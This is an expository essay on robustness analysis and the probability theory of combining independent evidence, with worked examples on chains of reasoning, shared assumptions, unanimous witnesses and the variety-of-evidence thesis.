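# Robustness analysis and the convergence of independent arguments

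## What does it mean for a conclusion to have several independent supports?

Robustness analysis means varying the methods, models or assumptions behind a result to see whether the result still holds. A result that does is robust. Physicists, biologists, economists and epidemiologists all use some form of it, usually because they think a finding reached by several unrelated routes is unlikely to be an accident of any one of them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about when this reasoning is sound.

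We might want to know whether a neighbour was at home on Saturday evening. A courier's records show a signature for the neighbour's parcel at seven o'clock. If the courier accepts signatures only from the addressee, and the clock on the courier's device was right, then the neighbour was at home at seven. This argument is a chain, meaning that all its steps must hold for it to support its conclusion. If a flatmate signed, it fails even if the clock was right. We could instead point out that the lights were on, the car was in the drive, and someone across the street heard the piano. Each of these is a line of evidence, meaning a body of evidence or reasoning that bears on the conclusion by its own method. If the lights turn out to be on a timer, the car and the piano still support the conclusion as strongly as before.

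### Chains and cables

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce argued that philosophical reasoning should form a cable, whose fibres may each be very thin, and not a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He was criticising Descartes, who he said had replaced the many-sided argument of the medieval schools with "a single thread of inference" that often depended on unnoticed premises. Peirce wanted philosophy to copy the successful sciences and rely on the number and variety of its arguments. He asked that the fibres be "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected", but the passage does not use the word "independent". Later writers added that requirement, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

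A chain of reasoning can be much less reliable than its weakest step, because an error at any step can make it fail. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher of science William Wimsatt supposed that each step has the same small probability of error and that errors at different steps are independent. If each step has a 10% chance of error, the probability that a three-step argument goes through is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For a ten-step argument, it is 35%.

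Adding steps to an argument makes it more likely to fail, but adding independent arguments makes it less likely that all of them fail. If three independent one-step arguments each have a 10% chance of error, all three fail only once in a thousand times. In most real cases, each argument has several steps. If each of the three has three steps, with a 10% chance of error at each step, then each argument holds about 73% of the time, and all three fail about 2% of the time.

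These figures give the chance that at least one argument is sound, not the chance that the conclusion is true. A conclusion can be true even if every argument for it is bad. For example, the neighbour may have been at home asleep while a flatmate signed for the parcel and a timer worked the lights. Working out the probability of the conclusion from the quality of the arguments requires the probability theory introduced later.

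### Wimsatt's definition and the warning attached to it

Wimsatt grouped a wide range of scientific practices under the name "robustness analysis" and described them as one procedure in four parts. The investigator examines several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something; looks for what stays the same across them; works out how far this agreement extends and what conditions it depends on; and explains the cases where it fails. Soler and colleagues later condensed this into a definition, quoted in *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023), that a thing is robust if it "remains invariant under a multiplicity of (at least partially) independent derivations".

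The fourth part of the procedure matters more than it may seem to. Wimsatt describes how engineers processing spacecraft pictures of Mars combined many images so that random noise averaged out and steady features grew stronger. Combining the images also removed Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it was never in the same place twice. Its disappearance was an effect of the method, and the scientists, who knew the moon was there, adjusted the program until it came back.

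The crucial condition is that the supports be "at least partially independent", and Wimsatt warned that investigators often assume this on little evidence. When they assume it wrongly, they get what he called pseudorobustness, which is agreement that seems to come from independent sources but is due to something they share.

The main example, from evolutionary biology, concerns group selection, which is natural selection among whole groups of organisms rather than among individuals. By the late 1970s, different biologists had built a dozen mathematical models on mostly different simplifications, and nearly all the models implied that group selection could matter only in rare circumstances. The biologist Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection overcame opposing individual selection across a wide range of conditions. When he went back to the twelve models,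 he found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model included at least three of these assumptions, and five models included all of them. Each assumption was biologically unrealistic and, on its own, strongly biased the results against group selection. One allowed groups to differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they produced new groups, although differences in reproduction drive selection much more strongly than differences in lifespan.

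Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and some were sceptical, but their models still shared the same weaknesses, so partisanship does not explain the overlap in assumptions. Wimsatt blamed a habit of thinking about groups as mere collections of individuals. His explanation is a conjecture, and laboratory experiments on beetles do not settle how much group selection matters in the wild. But the shared assumptions can be counted, and because of them the models cannot be treated as twelve separate findings.

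### What can agree with what

James Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, distinguished four kinds of robustness and warned against assuming that a reason for valuing one kind also applies to another.

Measurement robustness is agreement among different ways of measuring one quantity. A mercury thermometer depends on the expansion of a liquid, and an infrared thermometer depends on radiation from a surface. If both give 21 degrees, a flaw in the mercury tube cannot account for the infrared reading. Philosophers dispute this kind of robustness least. William Whewell described an earlier, related idea in the nineteenth century, which he called consilience, where a hypothesis also explains kinds of facts it was not made to explain.

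Derivational robustness concerns theoretical models. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, members of two groups start at random places on a checkerboard and have preferences about who lives next to them. Even when they want only a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, they end up in uniform blocks. As Houkes and colleagues explain, a modeller can change the size of the board or of the population and check whether the blocks still form. If they do, the size of the board was not responsible for them. It is much harder to tell whether anything follows about an actual city. Richard Levins, the biologist who introduced the word "robust" to this discussion, thought that true results could emerge where models that are false in different ways agree. Woodward denies that derivational robustness makes a result more credible, but Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in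 *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that it can.

Inferential robustness concerns whether one set of data supports the same conclusion under different assumptions. Thoma (2012), in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, gives the example of climate researchers who drew the same conclusion from one body of data on North American water when they changed their estimates of natural variability and their statistical method. Thoma points out that this result needs a different kind of backing from agreement between thermometers. Thermometers need to be independent because a common fault could make them agree. When there is only one dataset, the support depends on how much of the range of reasonable assumptions the researchers covered, since an untried assumption might have reversed the answer.

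Woodward argues, according to Houkes and Vaesen's summary in *Robust!*, that agreement across different assumptions warrants belief only if researchers have tried a complete set of assumptions, which in practice they never can. That seems too strict when belief comes in degrees. Suppose an analyst tries four ways of handling the gaps in a survey and reaches the same conclusion each time. If the analyst is 80% confident that one of the four is correct, the conclusion is at least 80% probable. A weaker version of Woodward's point still holds, because the 80% has to come from knowledge about the gaps, not from the agreement among the four analyses. A badly drawn sample would also undermine all four at once.

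Causal robustness is a feature of the world, whereas the other three kinds are features of research. A cause is robust in this sense if it keeps its effect when circumstances change. Thoma's example is a seasonal pattern in national income that persists in booms and recessions, and whether or not the government intervenes in the economy. Causal robustness is easy to confuse with robustness of method. Suppose that one trial of a drug enrols young patients, another enrols old ones, and the drug helps in both. A reader may take the second trial as further support for the claim that the drug works at all, or as showing that it works in old patients too. The second reading gives a broader claim, but only one trial supports each half of it.

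Separate arguments for a single claim are not on Woodward's list, but they raise the same issues. A historian may argue that a letter is a forgery because the paper is too recent, because the handwriting is wrong, and because the text contains a word that nobody used until decades after the supposed date. The three arguments have different premises, so an error about paper manufacture would not affect the argument from vocabulary. But the supposed date is a shared assumption, a premise on which several lines of evidence depend, and if the historian had it wrong, all three arguments would be undermined.

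Wimsatt saw a further benefit in having independent supports. He borrowed the physicist Richard Feynman's picture of a theory as a bridge with more members than it needs. When a premise fails, doubt spreads to the results that depend on it, directly or indirectly, but stops at any result that has support of its own. Wimsatt thought this might explain why working scientific theories survive the contradictions that most of them contain, even though in elementary logic any statement can be derived from a single contradiction.

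### The probability behind agreement

Five notions from probability theory make these ideas exact, and one medical example can carry them all. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use the case of a disease with two symptoms, internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system, neither of which influences the other. Imagine a clinic with 200 patients, half of whom have the disease. Each symptom appears in 80% of the sick and in 10% of the healthy. (These are the percentages of a worked example in Thoma.)

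| | Both symptoms | Bleeding only | Inflammation only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Healthy | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 100 |

The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence in question comes in. If a doctor knows nothing yet about a patient, the prior probability of disease is 50%.

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that a conclusion is true to the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

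The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For bleeding, it is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. This matches the table, where 80 of the 90 patients who bleed are sick.

Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Among the sick, 80% have inflammation, and among the sick who bleed the figure is still 80% (64 out of 80). Among the healthy, 10% have inflammation whether or not they bleed. Under this condition the likelihood ratios multiply, so both symptoms together have a ratio of 8 × 8 = 64 and raise the probability of disease to 98%. The result still depends heavily on the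 prior. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the same two symptoms raise the probability only to 39%.

Two things are correlated when one is more common, or less common, where the other is present. Across the whole clinic, 45% of patients have inflammation, but among those who bleed, 72% do (65 out of 90). So the symptoms are strongly correlated, even though they are conditionally independent. The disease produces the correlation, because bleeding makes it more likely that the patient is sick, and sick patients tend to have inflammation. Once the doctor knows whether the patient is sick, learning that the patient bleeds doesn't change the probability of inflammation.

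The reports of two honest witnesses match more often than they would by chance because both depend on what happened. An investigator needs the witnesses' errors to be independent, but should not require their reports to be uncorrelated overall. If two reports are conditionally independent given whether the hypothesis is true, and also uncorrelated overall, at least one of them carries no information about the hypothesis. Kuorikoski and colleagues state the requirement for methods in general: given that the result holds, or given that it does not, one method's success should not depend on whether another succeeds.

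The requirement has to hold both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and the second case is easy to forget. Suppose that some healthy patients at the clinic have an unrelated infection that causes both symptoms. Each symptom still appears in 10 of the 100 healthy patients, but 5 of the 100 now have both, instead of 1. The figures for sick patients stay the same. The likelihood ratio for the pair falls from 64 to 12.8 (64% divided by 5%), and the probability of disease falls from 98% to 93%. The second symptom still helps, but much less than it would if the symptoms were independent among healthy patients.

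Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, gives the general rule. The joint likelihood ratio is the product of the two separate ones, times a correction:

joint ratio = ratio 1 × ratio 2 × (S if the hypothesis is true ÷ S if it is false)

Here S is the probability of getting both pieces of evidence divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. At the clinic, S is 1 among the sick and 5 among the healthy, so the product, 64, is divided by 5.

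The formula does not refer to the kind of source, so Dethier concludes, against Woodward, that agreement among models and agreement among experiments deserve the same analysis. This is hard to dispute as a point about the formula. However, an investigator still has to choose the numbers that go into it, and Woodward's distinctions remain useful for that. Two thermometers that work on different physical principles give an investigator some reason to put S near 1 even where the reading is wrong. Twelve models that each make at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions give no such reason.

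## How much should agreement raise confidence?

### Multiplying along a chain

The probability that every step of a chain holds is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Ten steps at 0.9 each therefore come to about 0.35. The steps don't have to be independent, but each 0.9 has to be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones hold.

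Someone who has judged each premise separately can't simply multiply the probabilities. If ten premises are each 90% probable and we don't know how they are related, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from zero to 90%. It is 90% if they are always true or false together, and zero if exactly one of them is false in every possible case. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (one minus its probability) never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Patrick Suppes proved this rule in 1966, and Ernest Adams later refined it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains. Three premises at 90% therefore guarantee a conclusion that is at least 70% probable, but with ten such premises the rule sets no minimum above zero.

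Adams's refinement gives less weight to a premise's uncertainty when the argument can do without that premise. Suppose a conclusion needs premise A and either B or C, where A has an uncertainty of 1/11 and B and C have 2/11 each. Adding the three uncertainties gives 5/11. But the conclusion still follows if either B or C is removed, so their uncertainties count only half, and the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 3/11.

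The probability that a chain holds is only a floor for the probability of its conclusion, because the conclusion may be true for some other reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as a sum:

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(conclusion if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

If the ten steps together guarantee the conclusion, the first term is 0.35. If the conclusion would still have a 20% chance of being true when at least one step fails, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, and the total is 48%. The total is 35% only if the conclusion requires every step to hold, as when a rocket needs all ten valves to open. Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises to get the probability of its conclusion therefore assumes that the conclusion can't be true in any other way.

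Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in arguments that a disaster is very unlikely, where the risk from the argument being wrong can be much larger than the risk it estimates. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a dangerous particle of "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into strange matter. They put it below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. A flaw wouldn't make disaster certain, but the risk would depend mostly on how likely disaster was if the argument were wrong, which the estimate doesn't cover.

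A second, independent argument helps here because both would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, argued from several physical theories that any such black holes would decay at once. In case those theories were wrong, it also argued that cosmic rays would have made similar black holes inside dense stars, and that those stars have lasted too long for the black holes to be dangerous.

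### Why likelihood ratios multiply

Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, which the Royal Society published anonymously in 1699, is one of the earliest attempts to compare chains with parallel supports. For a story passed from one person to the next, Hooper multiplied their credibilities. If each person is worth 100/106 of certainty, the story's credibility falls to about half after twelve people. For witnesses who testify in parallel, he multiplied the amounts by which each falls short of certainty. Two witnesses worth 5/6 each leave a shortfall of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, so together they give 35/36 of certainty, and three give 215/216.

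Hooper's rule for concurrent witnesses leaves out how probable the event was to begin with. If two independent witnesses are each right five times in six, each report has a likelihood ratio of 5, and together they have a ratio of 25. Their agreement would raise the probability of an event from 50% to about 96%, but from 0.1% to only about 2.4%.

Alan Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that appeared in typeset form in 2015, called the correct rule the factor principle: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, or factor. For two pieces of evidence, the factor is

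P(E1 and E2 if H is true) ÷ P(E1 and E2 if H is false)

The numerator equals the probability of E1 if H is true, times the probability of E2 if H is true and E1 has occurred. Under conditional independence, the second factor is the probability of E2 if H is true. The denominator splits in the same way, provided that the independence also holds when H is false. The fraction then equals the ratio for E1 times the ratio for E2.

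Turing gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using statistics that Turing admitted were inaccurate, these facts have likelihood ratios of 2.7, 2.4 and 10, which multiply to about 64. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the evidence raises them to 16 to 1. Codebreakers had to combine thousands of such factors, so they converted them to logarithms and added these as scores.

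Suppose a museum wants to know whether an unsigned painting is by a certain artist. The curator's prior probability that it is genuine is 0.2. Each expert has a 0.7 chance of being reliable, and a reliable expert always gives the right answer. An unreliable expert says yes half the time, whoever painted the picture. If the painting is genuine, an expert says yes with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. If it isn't, only unreliable experts say yes, so the probability is 0.15. The likelihood ratio of one yes is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. This turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%.

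If three independent experts say yes, the combined ratio is 5.7 cubed, or about 182 using the unrounded figure, and the probability is 98%. A no has the inverse ratio and cancels a yes, so a five-to-four vote in favor among nine independent experts raises confidence only as much as a single yes.

Conditional independence is often hardest to satisfy when the hypothesis is false, because there are usually many ways for it to be false. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, gives the example of two instruments with unrelated errors that measure the same quantity. Suppose the quantity is a length and the hypothesis is that it is exactly 100 centimetres. If the hypothesis is true, knowing one reading does not help us predict the other. If it is false, the length might be 99 or 150 centimetres. A first reading close to 100 then makes 99 more likely, which makes a second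 reading close to 100 more likely too.

Johnson proved that when exactly one of three or more rival hypotheses is true, and the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its denial, at most one piece can change the probability of any hypothesis. Johnson recommends assuming independence only given each specific hypothesis. In the museum example, "not by the artist" covers both a clumsy forgery and the work of a gifted pupil. The pupil's work might fool several good experts at once, so the curator should work out the probability of three yeses separately for each case.

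### When the experts share a weakness

Suppose instead that all three experts learned the same method from the same teacher. There is a 0.7 chance that the method works and all three answer correctly. If it doesn't work, all three give the same answer, which is equally likely to be yes or no whether or not the painting is genuine. The probability of three yeses is now 0.85 if the painting is genuine and 0.15 if it isn't, the same as for a single expert's yes. The curator should still be 59% confident, because the first answer already determined the other two. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about votes among AI systems, where any number of perfectly correlated votes have the weight of one.

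This result depends on what the experts share. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier contrast their model of an unreliable source with an older one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which sources can share their unreliability and still each answer independently at random. If the museum's experts behaved like that, three yeses would raise the probability to 83%, because three experts answering at random would seldom all say yes. Claveau and Grenier find it strange that sources would share a fault but not the direction of the resulting error, so in their model a faulty method has a fixed bias. Their model fits a bad method better, while the older one fits three experts who are all guessing from a photograph too blurred to use.

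Most real cases fall between complete independence and complete dependence. Return to the independent experts, and suppose that they all compare the painting with one reference picture in the museum's collection. There is a 10% chance that the reference picture is not by the artist. In that case, the experts all say yes together or all say no together, with equal probability, whoever painted the new picture. The likelihood ratio for n yeses out of n is then

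(0.9 × 0.85ⁿ + 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.15ⁿ + 0.05)

| Experts, all saying yes | Ratio if fully independent | Ratio with the shared assumption | Probability that the painting is genuine | Probability that the reference picture is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 52% | 16% |
| 3 | 182 | 11.4 | 74% | 31% |
| 10 | 34 million | 4.5 | 53% | 59% |
| 20 | about 10¹⁵ | 1.7 | 30% | 88% |

The curator's confidence is highest when three experts are unanimous. Ten experts raise it barely more than one does, and twenty leave it not far above the initial 20%.

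The ratio rises at first because the second and third yes nearly rule out separate mistakes by the experts. For a painting that isn't genuine, separate mistakes produce a single yes 13.5% of the time, but three yeses only 0.3% of the time. After that, almost the only way to get unanimous yeses for such a painting is a bad reference picture, which has a 5% chance of producing them however many experts there are.

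Meanwhile, as the number of experts grows, unanimity becomes unlikely even if the painting is genuine, because experts are fallible and some of them should get it wrong. With a good reference picture and a genuine painting, three experts all say yes 61% of the time, ten 20% of the time, and twenty only 4% of the time. With a bad reference picture, twenty experts all say yes half the time. So when twenty experts agree, the curator should conclude that the reference picture is probably bad.

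In this example, a bad reference picture never produces a split vote, so one no among ten answers would prove that the reference picture is good. The nine yeses would then count in full, and the ratio would rise from 4.5 to about a million. This also explains why an extra yes can lower confidence. After nineteen yeses, the probability that the painting is genuine is 31%. There is a 2% chance that the twentieth expert will say no, which would make the curator practically certain that the painting is genuine, and a 98% chance of another yes, which would lower the probability to 30%.

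The jump to a million results from assuming that a bad reference picture always produces perfect agreement. If a bad picture allowed even a little disagreement, a lone dissenter would be much less informative. The lesson about the size of the shared risk doesn't depend on that assumption. With four experts, if the curator could check the reference picture and reduce the chance of error from 10% to 1%, the highest possible ratio would rise from 11.4 to about 95 and the probability to 96%, which hiring more experts could never achieve.

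### Too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this rise and fall in general. In their model, a measuring process has a small chance of a hidden failure that affects every measurement in the same way.

Their simplest example is an imaginary Roman pot found in Britain, which was equally likely to have been made in Britain or in Italy. British clay contains a trace element that a laboratory test can detect, but each test is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element deliberately. Half of these pots are British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises with each positive result up to the fifth, when it reaches about 95%, and then falls. It is about 62% after twenty positive results and approaches 50% as more accumulate.

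Gunn and colleagues then applied the model to police line-ups. In an earlier experiment with staged crimes, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit from a line-up that included them. When the culprit was absent, 80% picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six would be chosen about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues added a small chance that the whole line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and assumed that in that case each witness would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

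If half of all suspects are guilty and one line-up in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, after three unanimous witnesses. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, it peaks after five, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Gunn and colleagues' most famous example is a rule in the Talmud that if the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, unanimously found a defendant guilty, the defendant went free. The court had 23 members for ordinary capital cases. Using error rates from research on modern juries, Gunn and colleagues had each judge vote to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones. They assumed that in biased proceedings each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, a defendant whom all 23 judges vote to convict is about 59% likely to be guilty. With 22 votes the probability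 is 79%, and with 17, about the number expected for a guilty defendant in a fair trial, guilt is practically certain.

Gunn and colleagues admit that judges who talk to each other don't vote independently, so the exact curve can't be right. They still think the rule has a sound statistical basis. The calculation shows that such a rule could prevent some wrongful convictions, but it is little evidence of why the rule existed. The Talmud's reason is that a sentence has to wait until the next day in case someone finds a new point for the defence.

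In the blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman was unconvinced by the line-up result. He accepted that the mathematics was relevant to real problems, but objected that the paper contained no data from actual police line-ups and suspected that its conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence.

The suspicion is justified because, in the model, witnesses at a fair line-up each have an independent 52% chance of recognising the culprit. Ten of them would all succeed only about once in 700 attempts, so even a rare bias soon becomes the better explanation of their agreement. But if the culprit has a very distinctive face and each witness at a fair line-up has a 95% chance of picking it out, unanimity is more likely at a fair line-up with a guilty suspect than at a biased one, where each witness has a 90% chance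 of picking the suspect. With that one change, confidence keeps rising towards certainty as more witnesses agree. A commenter on Gelman's post noted that a striking feature can also mislead everyone. If all the witnesses remember blond hair and the suspect is the only blond in the line-up, they will agree even though nobody has done anything improper.

So confidence falls only when the hidden failure produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. The effect also depends on whether the failure destroys all the information. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of the contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If the tests on contaminated pots were poor but not worthless, the probability would fall for a while and then climb back towards certainty as the weak information built up. They also treat a line-up as either fair or badly biased, and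 say that the results would depend heavily on how common slight biases are. Nobody has measured this frequency, so the turning points at three or five witnesses illustrate the effect and shouldn't be used as rules for courts.

### Nearly infallible sources

Confidence falls because expected mistakes are missing, so the fall almost disappears when the sources hardly make any. Suppose each of the museum's experts is reliable with probability 0.999 instead of 0.7, and the chance of a bad reference picture is still 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 18.8 for one yes, 19.0 for three and 18.8 for twenty. Twenty such experts would nearly always agree about a genuine painting, so their agreement doesn't suggest a problem, but it adds nothing to a single yes. The ratio can't go above 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the probability can't go above 83%, however many experts the curator asks. The probability does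 eventually fall as more experts agree, but very slowly. Among a thousand experts, at least one might well have made a mistake, yet if they all said yes, the probability would still be 75%.

Gunn and colleagues found a real case of such a ceiling in cryptography, where computers have to check that very large numbers are prime. The Rabin–Miller test always accepts a prime, and each round of it wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After 64 rounds, the chance of accepting a composite number should be no more than 2⁻¹²⁸, a common standard of security. But every round runs on the same computer, and a cosmic ray can flip one bit in the program's memory so that it accepts every number, or at least every odd one. Gunn and colleagues used Google's data on memory errors to estimate that a program kept in memory for a month has about a 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ chance of such an error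 in one critical bit.

This probability is tiny, but more than 2⁸⁰ times larger than 2⁻¹²⁸. After about 21 rounds, a flipped bit is a likelier cause of a false result than bad luck in the test, and further rounds make almost no difference. Protecting the memory helps far more. If the computer checks a single parity bit ten times a second, so that an error goes unnoticed only when two bits flip between checks, the chance of a false result after a month falls to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. Stronger error correction brings it almost to 2⁻¹²⁸.

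## What makes pieces of evidence independent?

### Unrelated methods and unrelated results

When scientists call two lines of evidence independent, they often mean that the two rely on different equipment or different theories. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued, for example, that agreement between different kinds of microscope is convincing because they rely on unrelated physics. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They contrast it with conditional probabilistic independence, which requires both the condition from the clinic example and that each piece of evidence support the hypothesis on its own. They prove that two pieces of evidence that meet these requirements always support a hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. Ontic independence does not guarantee this.

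Ontic independence is a relation between two methods, regardless of what they are used to study. Conditional probabilistic independence is relative to a particular hypothesis, so the same two tests can be independent for one hypothesis but not for another.

Stegenga and Menon explain the connection with a network diagram. Suppose an inspector suspects that a factory is leaking solvent into the groundwater. Call this hypothesis H. If it is true, solvent is more likely to turn up in each of two nearby wells (C1 and C2), and a laboratory is then more likely to report solvent in the sample from each well (E1 and E2). Arrows run from each item to whatever it makes more or less likely:

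E1 ← C1 ← H → C2 → E2

Each report also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as clean sample bottles, which depend in turn on background theories. These assumptions have their own arrows into the reports. In the ideal case, the only path between E1 and E2 runs through H, so the reports are independent given H, like the two symptoms at the clinic.

If one laboratory analyses both samples, a second path connects the reports without passing through H. Both reports may then be positive because the laboratory's equipment is dirty. Stegenga and Menon represent pseudorobustness with a path of this kind.

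In one of their examples, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence in 1944 that DNA is the substance that turns harmless pneumococcus bacteria into virulent ones. They measured the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and absorption of ultraviolet light, among other things. But all six analyses used material that they had isolated and purified in the same way. Critics replied that the real cause might be traces of protein left in the material, since the chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein. A shared way of preparing samples did mislead the biologists who believed they had found a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Avery's team was right about DNA, however, so pseudorobustness weakens an argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

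The shared purification mattered because the critics had reason to doubt it. Stegenga and Menon think that any two methods share some background theory, and that this is harmless if the theory is practically certain, as wave optics is. The more confidence we want from the agreement, the more certain the theory has to be. The inspector would hardly worry about a one in a thousand chance of a shared fault, but someone checking a cryptographic key with the Rabin–Miller test would worry even about flipped bits, which are far rarer.

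### Two clues that point the other way together

Even methods with no doubtful assumption in common can produce evidence that combines badly. In one of Stegenga and Menon's examples, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla in California. The murderer left behind a blond hair and some type A blood. For every ten suspects from La Jolla and every ten from elsewhere, the numbers are as follows:

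| | Blond and type A | Blond only | Type A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Jolla | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Six of the ten blond suspects are from La Jolla, so the hair alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. The blood alone does the same. But of the six suspects who have both features, only two are from La Jolla, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

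The laboratory methods for testing hair and blood have nothing important in common, but the two features rarely occur together in suspects from La Jolla and always occur together in the other suspects. In Dethier's formula, each clue has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the correction for dependence reduces their product from 2.25 to 0.5.

In another of their examples, the hypothesis is that a hospital patient will live. A nurse reports that the patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that the patient is receiving another. Each drug helps such patients, but together they are deadly. Here the arrows run towards the hypothesis, because the drugs affect survival. Before we know whether the patient lived, the use of one drug is independent of the use of the other. But if we learn that the patient lived, the use of one drug makes the use of the other less likely. So knowing whether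 the hypothesis is true makes the reports dependent, whereas in the well example it removes a dependence.

One could object that drugs which react with each other are not ontically independent. Stegenga and Menon answer that we would then have to judge ontic independence case by case, with the hypothesis in mind, which would make it much more like conditional probabilistic independence. They admit that their examples are contrived and do not claim that such cases are common. They also admit that researchers can seldom know that the probabilities meet their stricter condition. Still, the examples refute the inference that if two methods share nothing and each supports a hypothesis, both together must support it more than either does alone.

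### Is more varied evidence always stronger?

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Landes (2020) notes in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that the philosopher John Earman called it a truism of scientific method in 1992. Here, "other things equal" means that the hypothesis starts with the same probability in both cases and each report would be equally strong on its own.

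Bovens and Hartmann tested the thesis with their model, in which a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one is a randomizer. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two instruments. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a randomizer says yes, one instrument gives stronger confirmation whenever

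(1 − a) × (1 − r) > ½

Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (r), an unreliable one gives a positive report at random 20% of the time (a), and the hypothesis starts at 50%. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the hypothesis to 84%, but two from the same instrument raise it to 88%. The same instrument does better because a randomizer that seldom gives positive reports would rarely give two in a row. The chance that the instrument is reliable therefore rises from 20% to 38% after one positive report and to 76% after a second. With two instruments, neither has repeated a positive report, so this evidence of reliability is missing.

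Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, replaced the randomizers with systematically biased instruments, so that a second positive report from the same instrument adds nothing, as with the museum experts who shared a method. With the same figures as before, two positive reports from one instrument leave the probability of the hypothesis at 69%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 84%. Claveau proved that two fully independent sources always give more support than one in this model.

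Claveau and Grenier then found that the thesis can fail even with systematically biased sources, because two reports can differ in which consequence of the hypothesis they concern as well as in their source. In the inspector's case, the samples can come from one well or two and go to one laboratory or two, which makes four possible structures.

Let p be the chance that solvent reaches a given well if the factory is leaking, and q the chance that it is there if the factory is not leaking. Let r be the chance that a laboratory is reliable, and b the chance that it says yes to every sample. Otherwise, it says no to every sample. Given whether the factory is leaking, the presence of solvent in one well does not change the chance that it is in the other. The table gives Claveau and Grenier's formulas for two positive reports, inverted to match the definition of the likelihood ratio used so far.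 The figures come from one of their examples, where p is 33%, q is 1%, r is 75% and b is 8.25%. The initial probability of a leak is 50%.

| Wells | Laboratories | Likelihood ratio of two positive reports | Value | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | (pr + b) ÷ (qr + b) | 3.7 | 79% |
| One | Two | (pr² + 2prb + b²) ÷ (qr² + 2qrb + b²) | 17.1 | 94% |
| Two | One | (p²r + b) ÷ (q²r + b) | 2.0 | 67% |
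| Two | Two | (pr + b)² ÷ (qr + b)² | 13.4 | 93% |

Claveau and Grenier proved that a second laboratory always helps, whether the samples come from one well or two. Using two wells and two laboratories is also always better than using one of each. But a second well does not always help. In this example, it lowers the probability of a leak from 79% to 67% with one laboratory, and from 94% to 93% with two.

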